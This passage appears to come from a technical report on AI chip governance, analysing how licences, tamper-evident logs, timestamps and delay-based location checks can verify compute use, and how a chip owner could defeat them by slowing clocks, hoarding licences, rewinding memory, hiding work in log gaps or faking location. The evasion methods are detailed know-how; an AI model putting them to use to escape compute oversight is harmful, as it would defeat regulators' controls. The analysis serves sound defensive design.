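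### How the Prover can postpone a date

A licence valid until 31 March ends on time only if the chip can establish that the date is still 31 March or earlier. Signed time messages cannot establish this, because the Prover can withhold the later ones. If the chip relies on its own clock, the Prover can extend the licence by slowing, stopping or resetting that clock.

Software companies have a similar problem when they sell time-limited licences, because customers can change the clocks on their own computers. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a commercial program, the License Manager, that reads the computer's clock when it starts and then counts forward by itself, so changing the clock while the program is running has no effect. It saves the time in protected storage, either on the customer's hard drive or in a hardware key attached to the computer.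 If the computer's clock is behind the saved time after a restart, the License Manager blocks time-limited programs until the clock catches up.

Checking the clock against the latest recorded time catches a clock that someone has set back past that time, but it can miss one that has stood still. Suppose a customer uses a program for eight hours a day and each morning sets the clock to just after the time the program stopped the evening before. The recorded time never runs backwards, but it advances by only eight hours a day, so a 30-day licence lasts 90 days.

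Thales also lets the computer's clock run up to 24 hours behind, for customers who work across time zones. An AI chip should not allow this. If it accepted any time within a day of the latest one recorded, its owner could restart it daily, set the clock back by almost a day each time and keep it on the same day indefinitely.

For stricter control, Thales offers hardware keys with their own battery-powered clock. When the battery runs out, the key stops working for time-limited licences, unless the software's publisher has allowed it to fall back on the weaker method. A publisher may well prefer the fallback, since a customer with a flat battery has usually done nothing wrong. On an AI chip, the same fallback would let the Prover weaken the protection by draining the battery.

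A module without a trusted clock could instead ask the Verifier for the date. It would send a nonce and continue only if the signed reply gave a date no later than 31 March. It could ask again after a set number of operations, since asking once a day would require a clock. The Prover might collect a reply on 31 March and deliver it in June, but that reply would permit only the work up to the next request.

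### A budget of work

A licence can state a limit on work directly and leave out the date. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts three things in each licence: a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip handles licences as follows:

1. When it starts up, it first checks that its firmware is genuine and then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
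2. It checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
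5. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

The device number prevents the owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents the owner from reusing it on the same chip. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz. If the owner halves the chip's speed, the licence lasts twice as long, but the chip does no more work in total.

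A licence measured in clock cycles limits the work done only if the meter counts the clock that drives the arithmetic. Suppose a chip produces its 1.7 GHz clock by multiplying a 100 MHz reference signal by 17, and the meter counts the reference signal instead. If the Prover can control the multiplier, it can replace the crystal with a 50 MHz one and raise the multiplier to 34. The arithmetic still runs at 1.7 GHz, but the meter counts at half speed, so a 6.8-day licence covers 13.6 days of full-speed work. If the meter counts the 1.7 GHz clock itself, the Prover gains nothing by changing the crystal, because 10¹⁵ cycles of arithmetic always use up 10¹⁵ cycles of allowance.

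Firmware is the quickest way to introduce such a scheme. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six. He also inferred from NVIDIA's published description of the H100 that the chip has the necessary security features. If so, chips already sold could receive the scheme as an update. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of a firmware version as low. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware for the chip can replace the key or remove the check. The trusted computing base therefore includes the chipmaker and every firmware release that the chip will still accept.

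*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, puts both a budget and an expiry date into each licence and has the hardware enforce them without network contact. A trusted work counter is enough to enforce the budget but not the date, though the date can still be useful as an extra limit. The chip would stop when it had spent its budget, when its own clock passed the date or when it received a signed time later than the date, whichever came first. If a Prover stopped the clock and withheld the signed times, the budget would still run out.

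### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's later design, the off-switch that spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, does not need to store licence numbers. Each block starts with no allowance and requests a licence with a fresh nonce, here a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, the owner sends them to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for each. Each block checks its licence's signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the block's circuits, then adds the permitted amount to its allowance.

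Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, which account for most of a block's size. The block gets its random numbers from a ring oscillator, a circuit of perhaps 70 transistors, and relies on the oscillator's irregularity. That irregularity would make it a bad clock, but the block does not use it to keep time.

Petrie describes the blocks as working only if they have "recently" received authorisation. A block without a clock cannot measure how long ago that was, so "recently" means within a certain number of operations. A "daily" licence allows a day's work at full speed, so a chip that runs for an hour a day could make one licence last almost a month.

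A budget therefore limits how much the Prover can compute after the authority stops signing, but not when. Suppose the authority cuts off a cluster on 1 March, when each chip has a week's allowance left. The Prover can leave the chips idle and use that allowance in September. The Verifier has to assume the Prover can still use it until there is evidence otherwise.

An inspector can remove the uncertainty by watching the owner switch the chips off. When the chips restart, every block's allowance is zero and each block needs a licence for a new nonce. In the firmware design, switching off also clears the meter, but a chip with unused licences in its memory could start again. With either design, the Prover has to let the inspector in.

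### Hoarded licences and rewound memory

In the firmware design, hoarded licences are files with no expiry date, so an owner who obtains 52 weekly licences in advance can run a chip for almost a year after the authority stops signing. Petrie proposes issuing more licences only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used the earlier ones. The report needs a fresh nonce from the authority, or the owner could send an old report. An owner could still hold one or two licences in reserve for network failures, and the authority would count them as work it can no longer prevent.

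In the off-switch design, storing licence files is nearly useless because each licence fits only one nonce. An owner could instead build up allowance inside the chip, since a block adds each new licence to its existing allowance. As with saved credit under a rate limit, idle chips could accumulate enough allowance for a year's work, but the owner would have to keep them powered the whole time because any power cut would erase it.

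The authority cannot easily tell from the blocks whether an owner is stockpiling licences. The blocks contain no secret keys, so there are none to extract, but they also cannot sign a statement of how much allowance they have left. The block therefore has to cap the total allowance itself. Capping only the size of each licence in hardware, as *Resourced Authority* does, would not be enough, because the owner could load many small licences. One simple way to cap the total is to have each new licence replace the remaining allowance instead of adding to it, although an owner who renewed early would lose whatever was left. The Prover could still keep one signed reply in reserve and load it when the allowance ran out, so it could save up at most two licences' worth of work.

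A Prover could also try to restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. If the firmware design keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the Prover can copy the memory, use a licence, write the old copy back and use the licence again. Signing the record does not help, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

Petrie proposes using eFuses, tiny links on the chip that can change state only once. He estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one eFuse per licence, 100 would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones. Power cuts could use them up much faster, because a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers down and needs a new licence when it restarts. If every interruption in Meta's Llama training run had cut the power to all the chips, 100 eFuses would have lasted less than two weeks.

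A chip with no secure memory can ask for authorisation each time it starts, using a random number, or nonce. The off-switch uses the same idea. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences issued over five years, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match an old one would be about 10⁻²⁵. This assumes the nonces are truly random. If the Prover could force the generator to repeat itself, old licences would work again, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

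The current nonce must also stay out of memory that the Prover can rewrite. If the chip saved its blocks' state to external memory before sleeping, the Prover could restore an earlier nonce and reload its licence. Memory that the Prover can only reset to zero is much safer, because the block can treat zero as a new start and require a new licence.

Some blocks could use a counter instead of random numbers. Each would combine its own number with a count of the licences it had used, stored in antifuses, each of which can change only once. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuse bits per block. Writing to antifuses takes a high-voltage supply, which Petrie warns an attacker might disable, so the block should check that the count has changed before it adds to its allowance.

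Any of these attacks has to work on a large scale, because a laboratory technique that unlocks one chip at a time is little use for training a large model. Petrie therefore gives priority to attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. The off-switch adds more work, because the Prover would have to rewind most of the blocks on every chip. A state would have the resources to do more of this than a smuggler would.

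### Days, weeks or months

The allowance determines how much work the Prover can do after a cut-off. The table assumes every chip has one full licence left. The smaller cluster matches the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, and the larger one is ten times as fast.

| Allowance per chip | Licences per chip in five years | Work left at 10²⁰ operations a second | Work left at 10²¹ operations a second |
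|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,826 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| One week | 261 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 61 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

If the ceiling for a training run is 10²⁵ operations, a daily allowance keeps the smaller cluster just below it. A weekly allowance would let that cluster reach six times the ceiling. The larger cluster would need an allowance of less than three hours to stay below the ceiling. If the Prover has kept a signed reply in reserve, it can do twice as much work under each of these allowances.

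The authority may also want to stop people from using a model that is already trained, and a day's allowance is generous for that. A model with 405 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹, to produce one token. With a day's allowance, the smaller cluster could produce at most about ten trillion tokens. If the authority fears what a running model might do, it would need allowances of minutes or hours, and a short network failure would then stop honest owners too.

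Frequent renewal also means more traffic out of the data centre. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks sends 160 kilobytes for each renewal, and 100,000 chips send 16 gigabytes. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip and acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may worry about leaks. Nonces are hard to check for leaks because an inspector cannot tell random numbers from encrypted data.

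Petrie proposes monthly allowances for one type of block that uses no cryptography and so would survive a breakthrough in code-breaking. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid licence must give their values. Every licence reveals part of the secret, so the authority must issue few of them. Petrie estimates that after five years the Prover might know half the bits and would need 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year if the block enforced a one-second delay between guesses.

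That estimate seems too optimistic. Some nonces will happen to select mostly bits that the Prover already has. If the Prover can request a new nonce for every guess, it will succeed after about 1.8 million tries on average, or six weeks if the block takes a second to issue each nonce and another to check the answer. The Prover can also shorten these delays by speeding up the oscillator that sets them. Using more secret bits would solve both problems.

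### Certificates on a chip with no calendar

Digital certificates pose the same problem, since a chip without a calendar clock cannot check their expiry dates. In Eliasvan (2025), *Debug Authentication Certificate Validity Period for STM32H7S3*, a developer asked the chipmaker STMicroelectronics how to put an expiry date on certificates that reopen one of its microcontrollers for debugging. An employee replied that an expiry date would be useless, because the microcontroller has no trusted date to compare it with. The employee suggested instead including a chip's identification number in each certificate, so that the certificate works only on that chip.

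Checking dates against a wrong clock can also lock out honest users. In *Wrong system clock vs X.509 date specifiers*, Howells (2012) told other Linux developers that machines sometimes refused to start a newly built system because their slow clocks made the certificate's start date seem to be in the future. He asked whether Linux should ignore the dates.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into processors and AI accelerators, mostly avoids the problem of expiry. According to its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), the certificate for a chip's factory identity expires in the last second of the year 9999. The Internet's certificate standard reserves that value for certificates with no definite expiry, such as those in equipment, as nelson noted in *Ensure that NSS validates certs with indefinite expiration dates*, a bug report for Mozilla's security software.

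When the chip issues a certificate describing its firmware, it copies the start and end dates from a file that comes with the firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the chip's permanent start-up code, gives the owner's dates precedence over the manufacturer's. These dates show the validity period the firmware's signer intended, not when the chip issued the certificate. A Verifier can compare them with its own clock when it receives the certificate, so the chip does not need a clock for this check.

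It is harder for the chip to determine whether to trust someone else's key. Caliptra does this with fuses. If a manufacturer's signing key leaks, burning the corresponding fuse makes the chip reject firmware signed with that key. Other fuses store a minimum version number, and the chip refuses any firmware below it, even with a valid signature. These rules depend only on order, so they work without a clock. But the number of fuses is limited. Caliptra has four for one type of signing key and 32 for another, and requires the version counter to reach at least 64.

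Somebody also has to burn the fuse. A cloud company has a reason to burn it in its own data centre, because it wants to shut out a stolen key, but in an AI agreement the Prover may be the one using that key. A signed list of revoked keys has the same weakness, because the Prover can give the chip a list from before the theft. If the lists are numbered and the chip stores the highest number it has received, the Prover cannot go back to an older list, but it can still withhold a newer one.

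The authority can get round this by including the current revocation list in each new licence, so that a Prover that wanted to keep its chips running would have to deliver the list to them. This would not work if the stolen key were the one that signs licences, since the thief could leave the revocation out. Petrie therefore suggests that chips require signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group, and that different batches of chips use different keys.

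## How can log entries be dated when the chip's clock may be wrong?

A chip has to check its own licence, but the Verifier reads the log and has an accurate clock. A module therefore doesn't need the correct date when it writes a log entry, as long as the entry lets the Verifier work out the date later.

### What the dates are for

An inspector uses the dates in a log to look for work missing from it, by adding up chip-hours as Baker and colleagues propose. If the chips ran for 24 hours and the declared jobs took only 16, the Prover must account for the other 8.

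Dates also let an inspector compare the log with other records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing cloud companies by adding up the computing each customer received, using allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. A customer could spread its work over several companies, so auditors would have to combine the companies' records. If one company's dates were wrong, work could be counted in the wrong month, or simultaneous jobs could appear consecutive.

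Power use provides another record. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of an NVIDIA H200 and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work (answering queries and standing idle). On the test day the model flagged all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An inspector could look up the log entry for the time of each alarm. But the shortest episodes lasted about five seconds, so if the log's dates were off by a minute, the inspector might look at the wrong entry.

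A false clock can hide the gap that undeclared work would leave in the log. Suppose a chip spends 16 hours on a declared job, and the Prover then finds a way to use it for 8 hours without the module. With an accurate clock, the log would have an 8-hour gap. If the clock runs 50% fast during the declared job and stops during the hidden one, the log shows 24 hours of declared work, no gap, and the right time at the end.

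The declared job would look slow, because the log would spread 16 hours' worth of operations over 24. But the Verifier might not be able to object, since AI chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the work. Scher and Thiergart also note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵. That would innocently explain all of the extra 50% in running time.

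A Prover can also set the clock back. Suppose an agreement requires companies to run safety tests before releasing a model. A company that released an untested model in March could run the tests in April with the clock set to February, so that the log dates them before the release.

### Order without dates

A hash chain fixes the order of log entries without a clock, because each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If the Prover changes entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. Updating the hash in entry 2 changes entry 2's hash, so entry 3 must change too, and so on to the end of the log. A Verifier that holds only the 32-byte hash of the latest entry can therefore detect any insertion, deletion, swap or other change to earlier entries.

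The chain does not show how much time passed between entries. It also does not stop the Prover from cutting off the end of the log if the Verifier has not yet received a hash that covers that part. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips keep a protected count of the records they have made and report it with a signature and a fresh nonce. If the count is 5,000 and the Prover hands over 4,990 records, ten are missing.

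### Dating an entry from both sides

The Verifier can date entries with its own clock, just as two newspapers were used to date the photograph in the first section. An entry must have been written after time A if it includes an unpredictable value published at A, and before time B if the Verifier received its hash at B.

For example, suppose the Verifier publishes a random number every hour, and each module sends it a hash every ten minutes:

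1. At 12:00 the Verifier publishes a number, and the module includes it in every entry until the next number arrives.
2. At 12:57 the module sends the hash of its latest entry.
3. At 12:58 the module writes a new entry, which contains the 12:00 number.
4. At 13:07 the module sends its next hash. Because of the chain, this one hash covers every entry since 12:57.

The Verifier can conclude that the module wrote the 12:58 entry between 12:00 and 13:07. If messages arrive promptly, this window is at most 70 minutes, the hour between numbers plus the ten minutes between hashes. Sending both every minute would cut the maximum to two minutes. To match entries to five-second bursts in a power record, the Verifier would need both about every second. With 100,000 modules, the hashes would total 3.2 megabytes a second, plus signatures.

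The Prover can still withhold messages, but this only widens the window, and the true time stays inside it. If the Prover holds back random numbers, the module keeps using an old one, and if it holds back hashes, they arrive late. The Verifier notices at once, provided that the module sends the random number it is using with each hash. With a licence, by contrast, the chip itself had to interpret a missing message.

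The module can add its own clock reading to each entry, and the Verifier can reject any reading outside the window. The untrusted clock then supplies the minutes and seconds, while the messages limit how wrong it can be. A clock running 10% fast would drift outside a 70-minute window within 12 hours. The Verifier would also detect a clock set back from April to February, because the new entry would contain April's random number.

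### From lab notebooks to AI agents

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed this method as a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add anything later. A more obvious approach, leaving a copy of each document with a service that notes the date, would let the service read the document and lie about the date to help a client.

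Sending only a hash keeps the document private. To stop the service from giving false dates, Haber and Stornetta link its certificates. Each certificate includes details of the previous one, and the service tells each client who came next. The service cannot give a document a future date, because it does not yet have the requests that will come just before that date. It cannot backdate a document either, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to include that document's details. Its only way to cheat is to invent a chain of false certificates, which must be long because a suspicious challenger can follow it through as many clients as they like.

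*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) states the two-sided principle directly and reduces the amount of data to publish. Its method hashes documents together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash covers them all. Anyone can put that hash in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries will keep on microfilm. In a cluster with 100,000 modules, one published hash could cover every module's log, and each module would need only 17 other hashes to prove that its own log was included.

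The hash function that a treaty's logs depend on may be broken while the treaty is still in force. Bayer and colleagues solve this by using a newer method to timestamp the document together with its old certificate before anyone breaks the old method. Haber and Stornetta had proposed timestamping only the certificate, but that fails if someone learns to construct two documents with the same hash, since the certificate would then be valid for both.

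RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, is the Internet's standard for time-stamping. A client sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a unique serial number. The token proves that the data existed before that time, but not how long before. The authority may state how accurate its time is. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, their times must differ by more than two seconds to show which came first, unless the authority guarantees the order. The standard does not require linked certificates, so clients have to trust the authority's clock.

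*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records the actions of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act by themselves. The software saves an agent's calls to models and tools, signs the record, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp and adds the record to an append-only log. Because the clocks of the machines running the agents may be wrong, the software uses their readings to order events from one machine, but uses explicit references between events to establish the order across machines. In tests, its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested.

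NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, because it must never delay the agent. A verification module should instead stop the chip if it cannot write to its log. Otherwise the Prover could fill the storage and then do whatever it wanted to hide.

### When the entry is newer than the work

Haber and Stornetta point out that if time passes between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that nobody backdated the document. Similarly, a random number in a log entry proves that the entry is recent, but the work it describes could be older. A Prover that writes its own log could do a job in January and log it in March, using March's random number.

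A timestamp shows when work was done only if the stamping is part of the work. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that passes linking information from each call to the next. A module that writes log entries automatically while the chip is computing achieves much the same.

Without such a module, Baker and colleagues suggest making the computation depend on a value from the Verifier. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the picks. If the Verifier supplies the seed at noon, any output that depends on it must have been produced after noon. A Prover that had done the work earlier would have to redo it with the new seed. The Verifier can later rerun a sample of the work to check that the Prover used that seed. If the Prover also sends hashes of intermediate results, the Verifier can tell that those results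 existed by the time the hashes arrived.

### Hashes on a line that both sides can watch

Cankaya and colleagues propose the most complete design of this kind for AI verification, a network gateway, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The gateway re-times the packets that enter and leave a data centre. It also hashes their contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, over a separate optical fibre.

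A passive splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes get out but cannot use the splitter to interfere with the signal. Both sides receive each hash at practically the same moment, and each can record the time with its own clock, so they don't need a shared clock and the gateway doesn't need to know the date. If either side later gave a false time for a hash, the other's record would contradict it.

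The Prover keeps the original traffic. When the Verifier picks a hash, the Prover has to supply data that produces it. A separate facility that protects the Prover's secrets then reruns the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random hashes would detect false records with 96% confidence, even if only one in a thousand were false.

The size of each group is a compromise. One hash for a whole month of traffic would take up almost no space, but the Verifier would have to rerun a month's work to check it, and could date the contents only to within that month. One hash per packet would be precise, but a cluster of 100,000 chips could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The Prover would also have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic, on disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre.

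The hashes give the Verifier a latest possible time for each answer that leaves the data centre. Incoming questions can give the earliest possible time, since the model can't have answered a question before it arrived. But the Prover could send itself questions that it had prepared in advance, so it would be better for the Verifier to add random values of its own.

Financial markets already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of Arista network taps, which can put precise timestamps on trading messages. Regulators in Europe and the United States require complete, timestamped records because some traders try to hide what they do. But an exchange controls its own network and watches outsiders, whereas in an AI agreement the party under suspicion owns the building that houses the equipment. Nobody has built and tested the complete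 gateway.

### What a gap can hide

No dating method helps with work that never enters the log. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would not directly catch a training run that stayed inside the data centre, though it would make the results harder to get out. They suggest also adding taps to the cluster's internal network.

Log entries from isolated clusters are harder to date. The Verifier's random numbers can come in through a one-way link, but that link can't carry the hashes out. An inspector could copy the latest hash at each visit and leave a new random number. With monthly visits, the Verifier could be sure only that the module wrote an entry sometime between two visits, because the Prover might have fed the module the hourly numbers late.

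If the connection fails but the module keeps running, the module can send a hash of the delayed entries once the connection returns. After a one-day failure, the chain still proves the entries' order and the work counter still gives the total work, but the local clock is the only evidence of when each job ran that day. If the module stops writing entries, the Verifier can time the gap with its own clock but has no record of what the chips did. An unchanged work counter would show that they did nothing, provided the Prover could not bypass it.

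The table shows how much work a gap could hide if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half that rate, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts. Satellites might fail to find data centres smaller than that, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Length of gap | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
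|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 3.0 × 10²¹ operations | 3.0 × 10²² operations |
| One hour | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| One day | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations, the larger cluster could do a little under half of a forbidden training run in a one-day gap, and would pass the ceiling in 2.3 days. Short gaps also add up, because a Prover can save a partly trained model and continue later. If all 100,000 chips had a ten-minute gap every day, they could do 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in those gaps over a year. The Verifier therefore needs to limit the total length of all gaps as well as the length of each one.

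Honest clusters will also have gaps in their logs, because hardware fails. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's experience to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day among 100,000 chips. If each failure stopped one chip from logging for a whole day, the gaps could hide only about 2 × 10²¹ operations a day. The Verifier could tolerate scattered failures and investigate whenever thousands of chips stopped logging at the same time.

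A Prover could blame a power cut for that. The Verifier could check this excuse with its own current probe, similar to Kimpson's, and could date the probe's recordings with hashes and random numbers in the same way as the log. But the Prover might corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the Verifier uses for comparison. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of such recordings made the monitor miss a run that mixed training with permitted work, without raising extra alarms that might have revealed the tampering.

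## Whose clock does a delay-based location check depend on?

A delay-based location check depends on the landmark server's clock, and the chip does not need a clock of its own. In a log, by contrast, the module's own clock is still useful for the minutes and seconds.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The server records the time on its own clock when it sends the nonce and again when the signed reply arrives. The signal travelled to the chip and back in that time, so the chip's distance from the server is at most signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

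In a millisecond, light travels 300 km in a vacuum but only about 200 km in glass fibre. The first section's limit of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply is based on the vacuum speed. If the signal travelled only through fibre, the limit would be about 1,000 km.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be (vacuum) | Farthest the chip can be (fibre) | Error if the server's clock is 100 ppm off (vacuum) |
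|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km | 15 m |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 150 m |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km | 750 m |
| 133 milliseconds | 20,000 km (anywhere on Earth) | 13,300 km | 2 km |

A cautious Verifier should calculate distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, because the Prover can choose the route and a radio signal travels almost that fast. If the Verifier assumed the signal went through fibre, a chip almost 1,500 km away with a direct radio link could appear to be within 1,000 km.

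Using the vacuum speed of light gives a looser bound on where an honest owner's chip is. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server, the cable takes a 450 km route, and the chip needs a millisecond to sign. The reply arrives after 5.5 milliseconds, so the server can conclude only that the chip is within 825 km.

Many published methods assume slower signals in order to get tighter estimates. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline of how to build such a system, has the landmark servers ping each other and plot the known distances against the delays. They draw a curve that about 95% of the points fall below, and use it to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. For about one honest measurement in twenty, the true distance exceeds this maximum. A Prover can also make a chip seem closer than it is by using dark fibre, which is spare cable that a customer leases for its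 own use. Suppose the curve gives a maximum of 600 km for a delay of 10 milliseconds. A fairly straight private cable carries a signal 900 km and back in 9 milliseconds, so a chip 900 km away would appear to be within 600 km.

The server measures only an interval, so a wrong date doesn't matter. A slightly fast or slow clock has little effect either. An error of 100 parts per million changes a 10-millisecond reading by one microsecond, which shifts the distance estimate by 150 metres.

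Deliberate tampering with the server would do much more harm, since a clock running at half speed would halve every calculated distance. The Prover must therefore have no control over the server. The outline suggests renting landmark servers from cloud companies to save money, but each company would then control a clock, which is a problem if the agreement also covers that company's chips.

The Verifier must also know where the server is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used 169 internet probes to locate a rented machine. One probe measured a round trip of less than a millisecond, although its registered location was far from the machine. The registered location was wrong, and the method discarded that probe because its result was inconsistent with the others.

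Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so a server usually sends about 20 pings and uses the fastest reply. With several servers, each server's fastest reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, so the rule has to put the burden of proof on the Prover. To show that a chip has not crossed a border 600 km from the server, its owner must produce a reply within 4 milliseconds. An owner who fails may have moved the chip or may have a poor connection, and the Verifier needs other evidence, such as an inspection, to find out which. The check does not cover shipping and storage because a chip in a crate can't reply, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out.

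### How long the chip takes to reply

The server's measurement includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each extra millisecond widens the vacuum bound by 150 km. Any of the TPMs that Hamidy and colleagues tested would sign slowly enough to add at least 4,500 km, and the slowest would make the bound cover the whole Earth.

The Verifier could subtract the expected signing time to tighten the bound, but this is safe only if the chip cannot sign faster than that. If the server subtracts 5 milliseconds and the chip needs only 2, the Prover can move the chip up to 450 km beyond the permitted distance. The safe choice is to subtract nothing, or only the shortest time in which any hardware could produce the signature.

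The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes a different correction. The server would first measure the delay to the claimed location with an ordinary ping, which does not identify the chip, and then treat the signing time as a small constant, likely below a millisecond. But the Prover also controls the machine that answers the ping. If the Prover delays that answer by 5 milliseconds, the server will allow for a slower connection and accept a chip 750 km farther away.

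The figure of under a millisecond is an estimate, not a measurement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* both report that developers have demonstrated a location check on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but neither gives the signing time or the network delays. The prototype, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls rudimentary, used landmark servers from Google's cloud service.

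Most AI accelerators cannot run the whole protocol, so according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor runs it and passes on messages that the accelerator has signed. If the main processor could sign by itself, the check would measure the distance to the main processor, and the accelerator could be in another country. Newer products that put both processors side by side reduce this risk.

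The check locates whatever holds the chip's key, so an owner could extract the key and leave it in a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying GPUs by small manufacturing differences instead. The server sends a number that sets up a race between the chip's many processors, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. In tests on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs was right every time.

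Each run took about 2.9 seconds, however, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back. The server therefore has to subtract the expected running time. A Prover that ran the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 4,350 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might gain such a margin by overclocking the chip or improving the program, and that variation in the running time could have the same effect.

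### Changing the delay to fake a location

Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017) showed in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* that ordinary ping programs are unsafe for location checks. Many of these programs write the sending time into the message and read it back from the reply, so the machine at the other end can change it. If that machine makes the sending time 20 milliseconds later, the trip looks 20 milliseconds shorter, even though nobody has touched the server's clock.

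Other ping programs keep the sending time in their own memory but send predictable messages at regular intervals, so a machine can work out when the next one is due and reply early. A proper location check avoids both attacks because the server stores its own sending time and the chip must sign a nonce it cannot guess.

Abdou and colleagues used these weaknesses to attack three published methods of locating computers. In one example, the attacker faked a location about 15,000 km from the machine's true one, and the method placed the machine within 71 km of the fake location.

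An attacker who can only add delay can still mislead some of these methods because they estimate a single position, such as the centre of the area where the circles overlap. Longer delays enlarge some circles, which moves the centre. Earlier researchers had found that such attackers could hide their location but could not choose which country they appeared to be in. Abdou and colleagues almost doubled the accuracy of this attack by modelling internet traffic better.

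To avoid this, the Verifier should accept a chip only if the whole overlap is inside the permitted area, instead of using the centre. If the Verifier draws the circles using the speed of light in a vacuum, added delay only makes them larger, so the chip is still somewhere in the overlap. A Prover that added delay would therefore make its own chip less likely to be accepted.

### A boundary that the chip checks by itself

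The chip can also do the timing. It sends a nonce to a landmark server, which signs it and sends it back. The chip measures how long this takes and disables itself if the reply is too slow. Regulators could use this for "region locking", where a chip switches off outside its permitted area even if nobody is monitoring it.

This version depends on a clock inside the Prover's hardware, and the Prover benefits from slowing it. Suppose a chip must stay within 1,500 km of a server and therefore accepts replies that take up to 10 milliseconds. If its clock runs at half speed, it measures a 20-millisecond round trip as 10 milliseconds, so the chip can be 3,000 km away. At quarter speed, which some frequency detectors would miss, the chip could be 6,000 km away. An ordinary clock error of 3% would shift the boundary by only about 45 km.

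*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats who starts the exchange as a detail that could affect security, but who times it matters much more.

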